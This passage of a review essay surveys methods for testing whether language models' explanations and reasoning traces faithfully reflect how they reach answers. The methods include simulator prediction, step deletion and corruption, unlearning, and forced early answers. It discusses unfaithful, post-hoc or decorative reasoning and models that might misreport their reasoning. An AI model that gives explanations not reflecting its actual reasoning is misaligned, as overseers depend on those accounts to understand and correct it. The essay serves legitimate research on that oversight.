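An explanation might help a simulator without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. The simulator could learn from it which features usually matter for heart disease, or just become more confident in the original answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family.

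| Models explained | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancies in the last column.)

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanation, even when the other model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, and Sonnet on her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. For a similar employee with a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not. All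 five simulators predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

But that case is not typical. Explanations from other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG in the table, so most of the gain does not depend on which model wrote the explanation. An NSG of 35% is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. The difference of two to four points between a model's own explanations and those from other models bears most directly on faithfulness.

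Some of the shared gain may come from reducing one common error. Without an explanation, the simulators often predicted that the model would change its answer when it did not. The simulator gpt-oss-20b made this error in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2% once it had the explanation. Mayne and colleagues see this as explanations correcting errors. However, almost any good argument for the original answer might lead a simulator to predict fewer changes, whether or not the argument describes the model's reasons.

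The source of the remaining advantage is uncertain. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have privileged access to information about themselves. Most of the models could draw on a hidden trace when they wrote their explanations, but the Gemma models, which do not produce such traces, still had a small advantage. The researchers take this as evidence of introspection. In their post, they add a simpler possibility, that models learn facts about their own behaviour during training.

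Gemma's result may also have a more ordinary cause. The researchers randomly varied whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. When the explanation came first, it was in effect a chain of thought and could have helped produce the answer, which no other model's explanation could have done.

### Traces against other explanations

The main results are about explanations that models wrote for a reader, in response to a prompt that asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors. Mayne and colleagues also tested raw traces from the Qwen 3 models, using three of the simulators. The traces also helped the simulators predict the models' answers, but consistently less than the explanations did. The traces were 5.4 times as long, averaging 722 words compared with 135, so the simulators may have had trouble finding the relevant parts. The models were also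 told to name the most important factors in their explanations, but not in their traces.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found the opposite. Three small models each answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study compared chains of thought and post-hoc explanations with feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the answer. The attribution method altered parts of the passage and measured how the output changed. A fixed template then turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the text of those sentences.

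| What GPT-5-mini saw | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

(The figures are gains in percentage points over predictions without an explanation, counting only exact matches.)

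Chains of thought came first for all three models, and again for Llama-3-8B when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulator. They even beat the attributions, which rest on a direct test of what influenced the answer. An attribution identifies which sentence a model used, but not what the model concluded from it.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also tested whether a trace from one model helps predict another model's answers. Llama's traces raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for those of the other two models. So about three quarters of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any model's answers.

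In one of its examples, the changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. The trace for the original question included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. After reading this, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Changing the question prevents simple copying, but an explanation can still reveal the new answer if the two questions are close enough.

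These two studies do not establish whether traces are better than other explanations. The post-hoc explanations of the Wikipedia answers were deliberately concise, while those in Mayne and colleagues' study were detailed and listed the relevant factors. The results may depend more on how much useful information each text contained than on when the model wrote it.

### When people make the predictions

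Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared different ways of changing a question. Some new questions came from language models, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. For the others, they drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation and made four kinds of edit:

- Replace a key term, for example by asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car.
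- Change a quantity, for example from "all birds" to "some birds".
- Add relevant facts, for example that the animal someone wants as a pet is a large wild tiger.
- Reverse an assumption in the original question, for example by supposing that France has a president and not a king.

When models acted as simulators, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one, with little difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. But these simulators could decline to predict. On questions with added facts, the weaker one scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is below chance for yes-or-no questions and suggests that declined predictions counted as mistakes. If so, part of the gain may have come from simulators making more predictions rather than better ones.

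Hong and Roth also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, and here everyone had to guess. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

People became much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate, which is worrying. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question a second time.

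Participants' written reasons help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the new question, and did little when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not discussed. Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

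Model simulators were also poor substitutes for the participants, making the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their participants had passed a qualification test and followed stricter rules about what an explanation implies. Most of the evidence that explanations help comes from model simulators, so it may not apply to ordinary users.

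### How much depends on the simulator and the questions?

Mayne and colleagues found that stronger simulators gained less from explanations. The three weaker ones improved by 11 to 12 points, and the two stronger ones, which judged fewer pairs, improved by about 5. Normalizing the gain only partly removes this difference. By my calculation from their averages, explanations removed about a third of the weaker simulators' mistakes and just under a quarter of the stronger ones'. A model's NSG therefore depends on which simulators are used. The ranking of models depends less on that choice, because the five simulators largely agreed on which models' explanations helped more.

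A model's score also depends on what the baseline simulators see. In another experiment, the simulators without an explanation saw only the new question, not the model's original answer. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest score in the main test, now had the highest in its family. It gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so seeing one answer greatly helped the simulators predict the others, regardless of the explanation.

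The choice of questions also affects the score. NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as the researchers let the two descriptions differ in more features. In the main test, NSG was about 35% for both Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, for which a model had to write the changed versions, it was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

Mayne and colleagues respond that explanations still helped on average when they varied the simulators, the prompts, the baseline and the distance between descriptions. This supports the claim that explanations help, but not any particular estimate of how much. They accept that the choice of questions is crucial and recommend building tests for the setting in which people will use a model.

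Researchers can also search for prompt changes that are likely to affect the model's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system in which one model looks for odd behaviour in another and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because the names of two parameters were misleading. If this explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The system ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, and sampled 30 responses to each prompt so that one unusual answer would not decide the result.

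Karvonen and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict the outcomes. It did as well from the transcript alone as with any of three tools for reading the target model's internal activity. They were not testing models' own explanations, but the comparison shows that a good baseline can be hard to beat. A capable simulator may be able to infer from the transcript most of what an explanation would add.

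### Can an explanation be faithful without having caused the answer?

In their post, Mayne and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness from causal faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer, and causally faithful if writing it helped produce the answer. NSG is meant to measure only explanatory faithfulness.

Suppose a model answers 30 from memory and then writes that it recognized a familiar triangle. This explanation is true, although it came too late to influence the answer. It is also useful, because a simulator can infer from it that the model may make mistakes on less familiar triangles. If the model had instead written out Pythagoras' theorem, a simulator would have had no reason to expect those mistakes.

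Mayne and colleagues think this distinction will become more important. They expect future models to do more of their reasoning in a single pass, without writing it down. Explanations would then less often help cause an answer, but people would still need to know whether the explanations were true.

The argument shows that an explanation can be faithful without being causal, but not that an explanation that helps prediction is faithful. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model, but they also assume the converse when they describe an NSG of 1 as "perfectly faithful". An explanation could also predict well because it contains useful facts about the task, or because the model has learned what it usually does but not why. Hong and Roth explicitly decline to infer faithfulness from better predictions, noting that an explanation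 can improve predictions and still be a persuasive story written afterwards.

A low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but would not help a person predict anything. A model can also truthfully report that it had no firm reason. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, nobody could have reliably predicted its next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot assess such an explanation without sampling the model's answer many times.

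These experiments also leave open whether the results would hold for a model with a reason to mislead, because they gave the models no clear incentive to misreport how they had reached their answers. This matters more for explanations that play no part in producing the answer, since the model could then write any explanation without changing its answer.

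## How much does one step contribute when it is changed or removed?

Researchers first changed whole traces to test whether a chain of thought helped produce the answer, and have since tried to score each step.

### Changing whole traces

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut its traces off after each sentence and asked it to answer without further reasoning. They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there. They had another model reword the beginning of each trace, and they replaced whole traces with rows of dots.

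The rewording and the dots were checks for influences that a reader could not see. The dots tested whether the benefit of a trace comes from the extra computation rather than its content, and they did not improve accuracy at all. The rewording tested whether the model stores information in its choice of words, and the reworded traces worked about as well as the originals.

Cutting traces short and planting mistakes gave very different results from one task to the next:

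| Task | Effect of cutting short | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy gain from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Finishing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

(The effects are roughly the average share of answers that changed, over all the places where the researchers could cut the trace or plant the mistake.)

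On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time without a trace, so it rarely needed one. But how much a model depends on its trace doesn't simply follow from how much the trace improves accuracy. On the logic questions, the traces often changed the answer but hardly ever improved the score.

Mistakes had a larger effect than cuts on all eight tasks in the study. This makes sense, because a cut only removes information, while a mistake adds false information. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied these figures and got 7.2%. When the planted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, even though the question still gave the correct figure. Some of the difference may also be noise, since the model wrote a new ending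 after each mistake and might sometimes have written a different one even without the mistake.

Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, the trace changed the answer less often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the trace had less effect for larger models and for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when a faithful trace matters more than accuracy.

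### Scoring a single step

These tests give one result for a whole trace. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead give each sentence a True-Thinking Score (TTS). A step with a score close to zero is decorative, meaning it looks like reasoning but has almost no measured effect on the answer.

Let y* be the answer the model gives after its full trace, s the step we want to score and C the steps before it. The experimenter stops the trace after s, adds the words "The final result is" and reads off the probability the model gives to y*. The experimenter also makes altered copies of the step and of the earlier steps, s′ and C′, by shifting their numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3. Comparing the probabilities gives two effects:

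- necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)
- sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

The score is the average of their sizes:

TTS = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2.

Necessity is how much altering a step affects the model's answer when the earlier steps are intact. It can be low simply because the model can work the step out again from the earlier ones. Sufficiency is whether the step can still lead the model to its answer when the earlier numbers are wrong, so the model can't rely on them to recover the step. The sign of either effect doesn't matter, because a step that makes the answer less likely has also influenced the model.

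Suppose a model adds 14, 27 and 35 in three steps: "14 + 27 = 41", "41 + 35 = 76" and "Check: 35 + 27 + 14 = 76". These are invented probabilities for the answer 76:

| Step | Earlier steps | Step intact | Step altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 + 35 = 76 | intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 41 + 35 = 76 | altered | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Check | intact | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.002 |
| Check | altered | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

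The second step scores (0.04 + 0.40)/2 = 0.22, nearly all of it from sufficiency. While the first step is right, the model can redo the addition and a wrong number in the second hardly matters. The check scores (0.002 + 0.004)/2 = 0.003. Zhao and colleagues count steps as decorative at 0.005 or below, so this one qualifies. After two wrong lines, the model gives a wrong total even though a correct check follows them. (The first step of a trace has no earlier steps to alter, so its two effects are always equal.)

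### How many steps are decorative?

A May 2026 revision of the paper reports scores for eight recent models on competition maths problems. Nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, a model found that the side of an octagon was 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute this more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

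High scores were rare. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Decorative and influential steps were mixed throughout the traces, although later steps tended to score higher.

Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, which seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and many of the multiple-choice questions in the earlier study were easy enough for the model to answer without a reasoning trace.

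The percentages probably overstate how many steps had no influence, because the experimenter asks for the final answer immediately after each step. After the second step of a ten-step problem, for example, the model may be unable to predict the answer, whether that step is right or wrong. The probability of y* is then close to zero in every condition, so the step's score is also close to zero, even if all the later steps build on it. This could also be why later steps score higher. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal paths.

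They tested the scores by deleting steps and giving the model what remained. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 traces shortened this way. Its traces for the competition problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but that is about the share that remained.) On grade-school problems, which were not in the training examples, the traces became 20% shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

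So the model can often do without the low-scoring steps once the trace exists, but it may have needed them while writing the trace. If we delete "14 + 27 = 41" and keep "41 + 35 = 76", the model will still answer 76, but it might never have written the second line without the first.

### Effects on later steps

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that measures how much each part of the text contributes to every later part, including the final answer. These parts, or units, are usually sentences, including those in the question.

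1. Remove one unit from the text and leave everything else as it was.
2. Run the model over the shortened text and record the log probability it gives to each remaining output unit, averaged over the unit's tokens.
3. Repeat this for every unit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log probability of each output unit from which earlier units are present.

For output unit t, with average log probability L_t, the linear model is

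L_t ≈ γ_t + Σ α_st · x_s + Σ β_rt · y_r,

where x_s is 1 if unit s of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and y_r is the same for an earlier output unit r. The coefficients α_st and β_rt are the importance scores.

The default version removes one unit at a time. Unless the experimenter adds a penalty on large coefficients, the regression then fits the data exactly, and each unit's score is the drop in log probability when that unit is removed. For example, if the average log probability of "41 + 35 = 76" is −0.1 with the full text and −0.6 without "14 + 27 = 41", the earlier step's score for its effect on the later one is 0.5. The True-Thinking Score might have missed this influence. However, a drop in log probability can also come from repeated wording, because a sentence that repeats the wording of an earlier one will become less likely when the earlier one is removed, whatever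 their logical connection.

AttriCoT takes relatively little compute because the model only has to read existing text. For a question of 5 sentences and an output of 100 units, it needs 105 passes through the model, plus one over the original text. Methods that resample the trace from each step, as one version of Thought Anchors does, must generate many new continuations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes a measure that needs the same number of passes however long the trace is, but it intervenes inside the model and relies on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features.

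Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT with perturbation curves on four models and five datasets. For each output unit, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier units in order of estimated importance and plotted how far the log probability fell. A good ranking produces a steep fall and so a large area under the curve.

On grade-school maths, AttriCoT's area was 3% to 19% larger than that of its closest competitor, a version of Thought Anchors that masks one sentence at a time. AttriCoT also came first in nearly all the other tests, although the competitor was slightly ahead for one model on logic puzzles. Asking a language model to read the trace and rank the units worked much worse. For traces from DS-Llama-8B, AttriCoT's area was 231, compared with 136 for GPT-OSS-120B's best rankings. Apparently, a strong model can't identify from the text alone which sentences made the later ones likely.

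However, the comparison favours AttriCoT because both the curves and AttriCoT's scores are calculated by removing units and measuring log probability. The curves show that effects measured one unit at a time mostly persist when several units are removed together, but they aren't an independent check on how the model reasoned.

### Steps that back each other up

Removing one step at a time can make two steps that both matter each appear to contribute nothing. If a trace works out 14 + 27 = 41 in two places, the model can still answer correctly when either line is removed, because the other still gives the sum.

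Wei and colleagues also tried a version of AttriCoT that removes random pairs of units as well as single ones. It increased the area under the curve by less than 1% on grade-school maths. This is weak evidence that such backups are rare, because the method would sample only 105 of the 5,460 possible pairs among 105 units.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with backups more systematically. Leo Gao suggested applying them to chains of thought in a 2023 post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, after noticing that models sometimes seem to ignore parts of their traces. Let v(S) be the model's performance when the trace contains only the steps in the set S. The Shapley value of step i is the average of what it adds to every possible set of the other n − 1 steps:

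φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weights make this equal to the average improvement from adding step i when the steps are added in a random order. If two steps are interchangeable, only the first one added improves the result, so each gets half the credit on average. Removing one step at a time would give both zero credit.

The main obstacle is the number of evaluations required. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) put the exact calculation at about 2ⁿ⁺¹ evaluations for n steps, or 2.1 million for 20 steps. Their sampling method needs at most 2mn², where m is the number of sets sampled for each step and set size. With m = 10, that is still up to 8,000 evaluations for 20 steps, compared with about 20 for removing one step at a time. They applied the method to mathematical expressions in worked examples they put in the prompt, not to traces the model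 had written itself.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that Shapley values assume steps can be added in any order, while order matters in a language model's text. Keeping the remaining steps in their original order partly answers the objection. But many of the subsets would still contain a conclusion without the steps that led to it, and the model would hardly ever write such a text.

### Errors that the model quietly corrects

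A model can also use its own knowledge to fill in a missing number or correct a wrong one, as with the square root in the triangle problem. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that changing the text therefore tests only whether the answer is consistent with it.

Another way to test a step is to remove its information from the model. For each sentence of a trace, researchers adjust some of the model's parameters until that sentence becomes less likely, then ask the altered model the question again and have it answer without a trace. If the answer changes, they conclude that the original answer depended on the information in that sentence.

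This only works if the procedure removes that information and little else. With LLaMA-3-8B on a set of science questions, the procedure reduced the probability of the target sentences by 43.2% on average. The model still gave the same answers to 98.3% of other questions from the set, and its score on a general knowledge test went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

Tutek and colleagues found that unlearning often changed the answers of all four models they tested. When an answer stays the same, the unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer. They therefore treat the share of traces that pass as a lower bound on how many are faithful. They also asked people to judge the steps, and people did not consider the influential ones plausible explanations.

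The test has a narrower use than the others. Zaman and Srivastava, who used it in their study of planted cues, note that it applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. This excludes the hard problems where the model most needs to write out its reasoning. Because the altered model answers without a trace, the test shows whether a sentence describes knowledge the model relies on, not whether writing the sentence helped. A trace could therefore pass even if the model had settled on its answer before it started writing.

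### Text the model would not have written

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) filter their edits so that the answer is less likely to change merely because the new text is unusual. They accept a corrupted step only if its length changes by at most two tokens and the model assigns it a probability not much lower than the original's. A typical edit turns "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" into "15 × 2 = 32 eggs".

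Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The margin M is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. After corrupting a step, they delete all the later steps and measure the margin again:

NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|.

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, NLDD is 75. (Ye and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant for each model so that models are comparable, but the constant cancels out in this formula.)

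The three models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On grade-school maths, NLDD was about 96 for Llama and DeepSeek and 61.5 for Gemma. On logic problems about invented creatures, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma, although all three answered at least 99% of the problems correctly.

A negative value means that Gemma became more confident in the right answer after the change. Ye and colleagues conclude that its reasoning was a rationalization with no causal role. But if changing the reasoning moves the margin by half its size, the reasoning does have a causal effect, even if an unhelpful one. The shift could also come from deleting the later steps rather than from the planted error. Ye and colleagues concede that deletion also makes low values hard to interpret, since a low value may only mean that the steps before the corrupted one were already enough.

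Zhao and colleagues' small numerical shifts keep a step's wording intact, but the result isn't always natural either. In one trace, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked its work. The procedure made several changes to the check, including changing a numerator from 1 to 4 and cos²x to cos⁴x. The model's confidence in cot x changed by less than one part in a hundred billion. Zhao and colleagues present the check as decorative, but it's also possible that the model detected that the altered algebra was nonsense and didn't use it.

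### Steps without numbers

Changing the numbers in a step is a poor test of a step that states a plan. "Use Pythagoras' theorem" contains no numbers, so Zhao and colleagues delete such steps instead. They then score deletions and number changes on the same scale, though Lanham and colleagues' results suggest that adding an error tends to have a larger effect than removing text. The test of sufficiency alters the earlier steps by changing only their numbers, so any plan in those steps stays intact.

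More importantly, a plan influences the answer by determining what the model does next, and an experimenter who deletes the plan and demands the answer at once can't measure that influence. In one of the paper's examples of a low-scoring passage, the model considers several ways to split a quadrilateral into triangles to find its area. The passage doesn't calculate anything, so it could hardly have made the final number more likely at that moment, but it may have determined which triangles the model measured. To find out, an experimenter would have to let the model continue from the changed step, as resampling does.

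For questions about everyday knowledge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each step to be coherent but subtly wrong. In a question about where to find magazines alongside other printed works, "bookstores" became "train stations". Low scores were as common on these questions as in maths, so shifting numbers isn't the only cause of the low scores in maths. But the model still had to answer immediately after the step.

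### Testing the tests

Lanham and colleagues admitted that they had no independent knowledge of how their model reached its answers, so they couldn't say how much weight each test deserved. Later researchers have looked for evidence inside models, built models whose reasons they know, or compared the tests with expert judgments.

Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on steps with very high scores and steps with a score of zero, and took the average difference as a direction. If the scores reflect whether the model uses a step, adding this direction to the model's activity should make the model use a step it would otherwise have ignored, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

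When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly despite an altered step, adding the direction made its answer wrong in 55.0% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0% for a random direction. Subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 55.7% of cases where an altered step had misled the model, compared with 26.9% for a random one. This is decent evidence that the score tracks something real inside the model. The evidence is weaker for other models. With a small Nemotron model on harder problems, a random direction restored 76.5% of the right answers and the derived one 91.2%, so almost any disturbance helped. The figures also come from whichever layer gave the best result, and the first test counted any wrong answer, even one that did not follow from the altered step.

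Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases where they knew which explanation was faithful. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

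| Change to the explanation | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Plant a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Reword it | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

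(Each cell gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B.)

Rewording was the most reliable test by a small margin. It scored above 0.5 in all eight cases, and reliably so in five. Scores on the other tests varied widely between the two models. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting an explanation short leaves broken sentences, and that the score reflects how a model handles odd text.

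They also found that tests work far better when they measure a change in probability than when they record only whether the answer changed. For cutting short, the yes-or-no version ranked 3.0% of the fact-checking pairs correctly, compared with 75.2% for the graded version. Much of this gap comes from ties, because a yes-or-no test gives both explanations in most pairs the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. Frequent ties still make a test less useful, since it can't separate the two explanations in a tied pair.

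The benchmark has its own problems. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and tried to change the models' beliefs by stating new facts in the prompt. This may not have worked for the analogies, because more than half of the time the models predicted the supposedly faithful explanation less well than the other one. The benchmark also rewards something different from what these tests measure. If the prompt already states that Rihanna is a researcher, an explanation that repeats this adds nothing, so replacing it with dots should make no difference. But an explanation that calls her a lawyer gives the model a second reason to answer no, so a test of influence could correctly find that the unfaithful explanation had more influence.

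Nobody has yet tested the True-Thinking Score, AttriCoT or NLDD on this benchmark. The benchmark compares whole explanations, so testing these metrics would require pairs of explanations that differ in a single step.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgment as the standard for faithfulness. Two experts labelled over 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. The paper then used these labels to evaluate eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces, including tests that alter the trace. Unfaithful traces were harder to detect on subjects that require a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models.

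The experts couldn't observe how the models reached their answers and relied on visible signs, so a test that disagrees with their labels isn't necessarily wrong. The most common sign was a skipped step, which accounted for about 24% of the faults they recorded. A model that went straight from the legs of a triangle to its perimeter might receive that label even if it had relied on every line it wrote.

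## Is the answer settled before the reasoning ends?

The True-Thinking Score depends on what a model would answer if it had to stop after a given step. If we ask for that answer after every step, we can see when the model settles on its final answer. When this happens early, the rest of the trace may explain a decision the model has already made.

### Forcing an answer after each step

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces short, as Lanham and colleagues did, but they track the answer sentence by sentence:

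1. Cut the trace off after sentence i, starting with i = 0 (no trace at all).
2. Add the marker that ends the model's thinking and the words "Therefore, the final answer is".
3. Record the model's answer and its confidence p_i, the probability it gives to the start of that answer.
4. Repeat this up to the last sentence, n.

They set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without a trace and its confidence with the full trace, τ = p₀ + (pₙ − p₀)/2, and put each step in one of three categories:

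- **No-guess:** confidence is at or below τ.
- **Mid-guess:** confidence is above τ, but the answer is not the one the model ends up giving.
- **Final-guess:** confidence is above τ and the answer is the final one.

The commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_{i−1}. Here is an invented curve for the triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm:

| Step | Text | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Category |
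|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no trace) | 17 | 0.20 | | No-guess |
| 1 | The perimeter is the sum of the sides. | 17 | 0.25 | +0.05 | No-guess |
| 2 | The third side might be 5 + 12 = 17. | 34 | 0.65 | +0.40 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | But then the triangle would be flat. | 30 | 0.40 | −0.25 | No-guess |
| 4 | 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13. | 30 | 0.95 | +0.55 | **Final-guess (boundary)** |
| 5 | The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. | 30 | 0.98 | +0.03 | Final-guess |
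| 6 | Check: 13² = 169, so this is right. | 30 | 1.00 | +0.02 | Final-guess |

With a threshold of 0.60, the model commits to an answer at step 4. The answer doesn't appear in the trace until step 5, but by step 4 the model can do the remaining addition without writing it down.

The step at which the model decides depends on how we define deciding. If we used the last change of answer instead of the largest rise in confidence, the model would have decided at step 3, when it was only 40% confident. The largest rise can also mislead, because the model may become confident in a wrong answer. If it had been 85% confident of the wrong answer 34 after step 2, we would have placed the boundary there.

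### How early is the boundary?

Scalena and colleagues tested three open-weight models on competition maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They analysed a trace only if the model could not answer correctly without it and the full trace raised the probability of the right answer by at least 0.5.

Confidence usually rose suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for one set of maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B's confidence often crossed the threshold after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. In all the traces, confidence then stayed above the threshold, even though later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the answer. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

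They checked this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for hard maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When they changed 20% of the numbers before it and deleted everything after it, the model kept its answer only 61% of the time. When they changed half the numbers instead, the first figure fell to 72% and the second to 27%.

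This is good evidence that the steps before the boundary matter more, although the comparison isn't quite fair. In the first condition the model still had all the intact reasoning that had led to its answer, while in the second it had only the question and the damaged reasoning. The later steps also affect the answer, since changing half their numbers in the first condition changed 28% of the answers.

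### How often does the answer change at all?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the last change in the forced answer as the point of decision. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Unlike Scalena and colleagues, they kept the questions that the model could answer without reasoning.

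These averages combine very different tasks:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Brief changes per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 0.14 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 2.02 |
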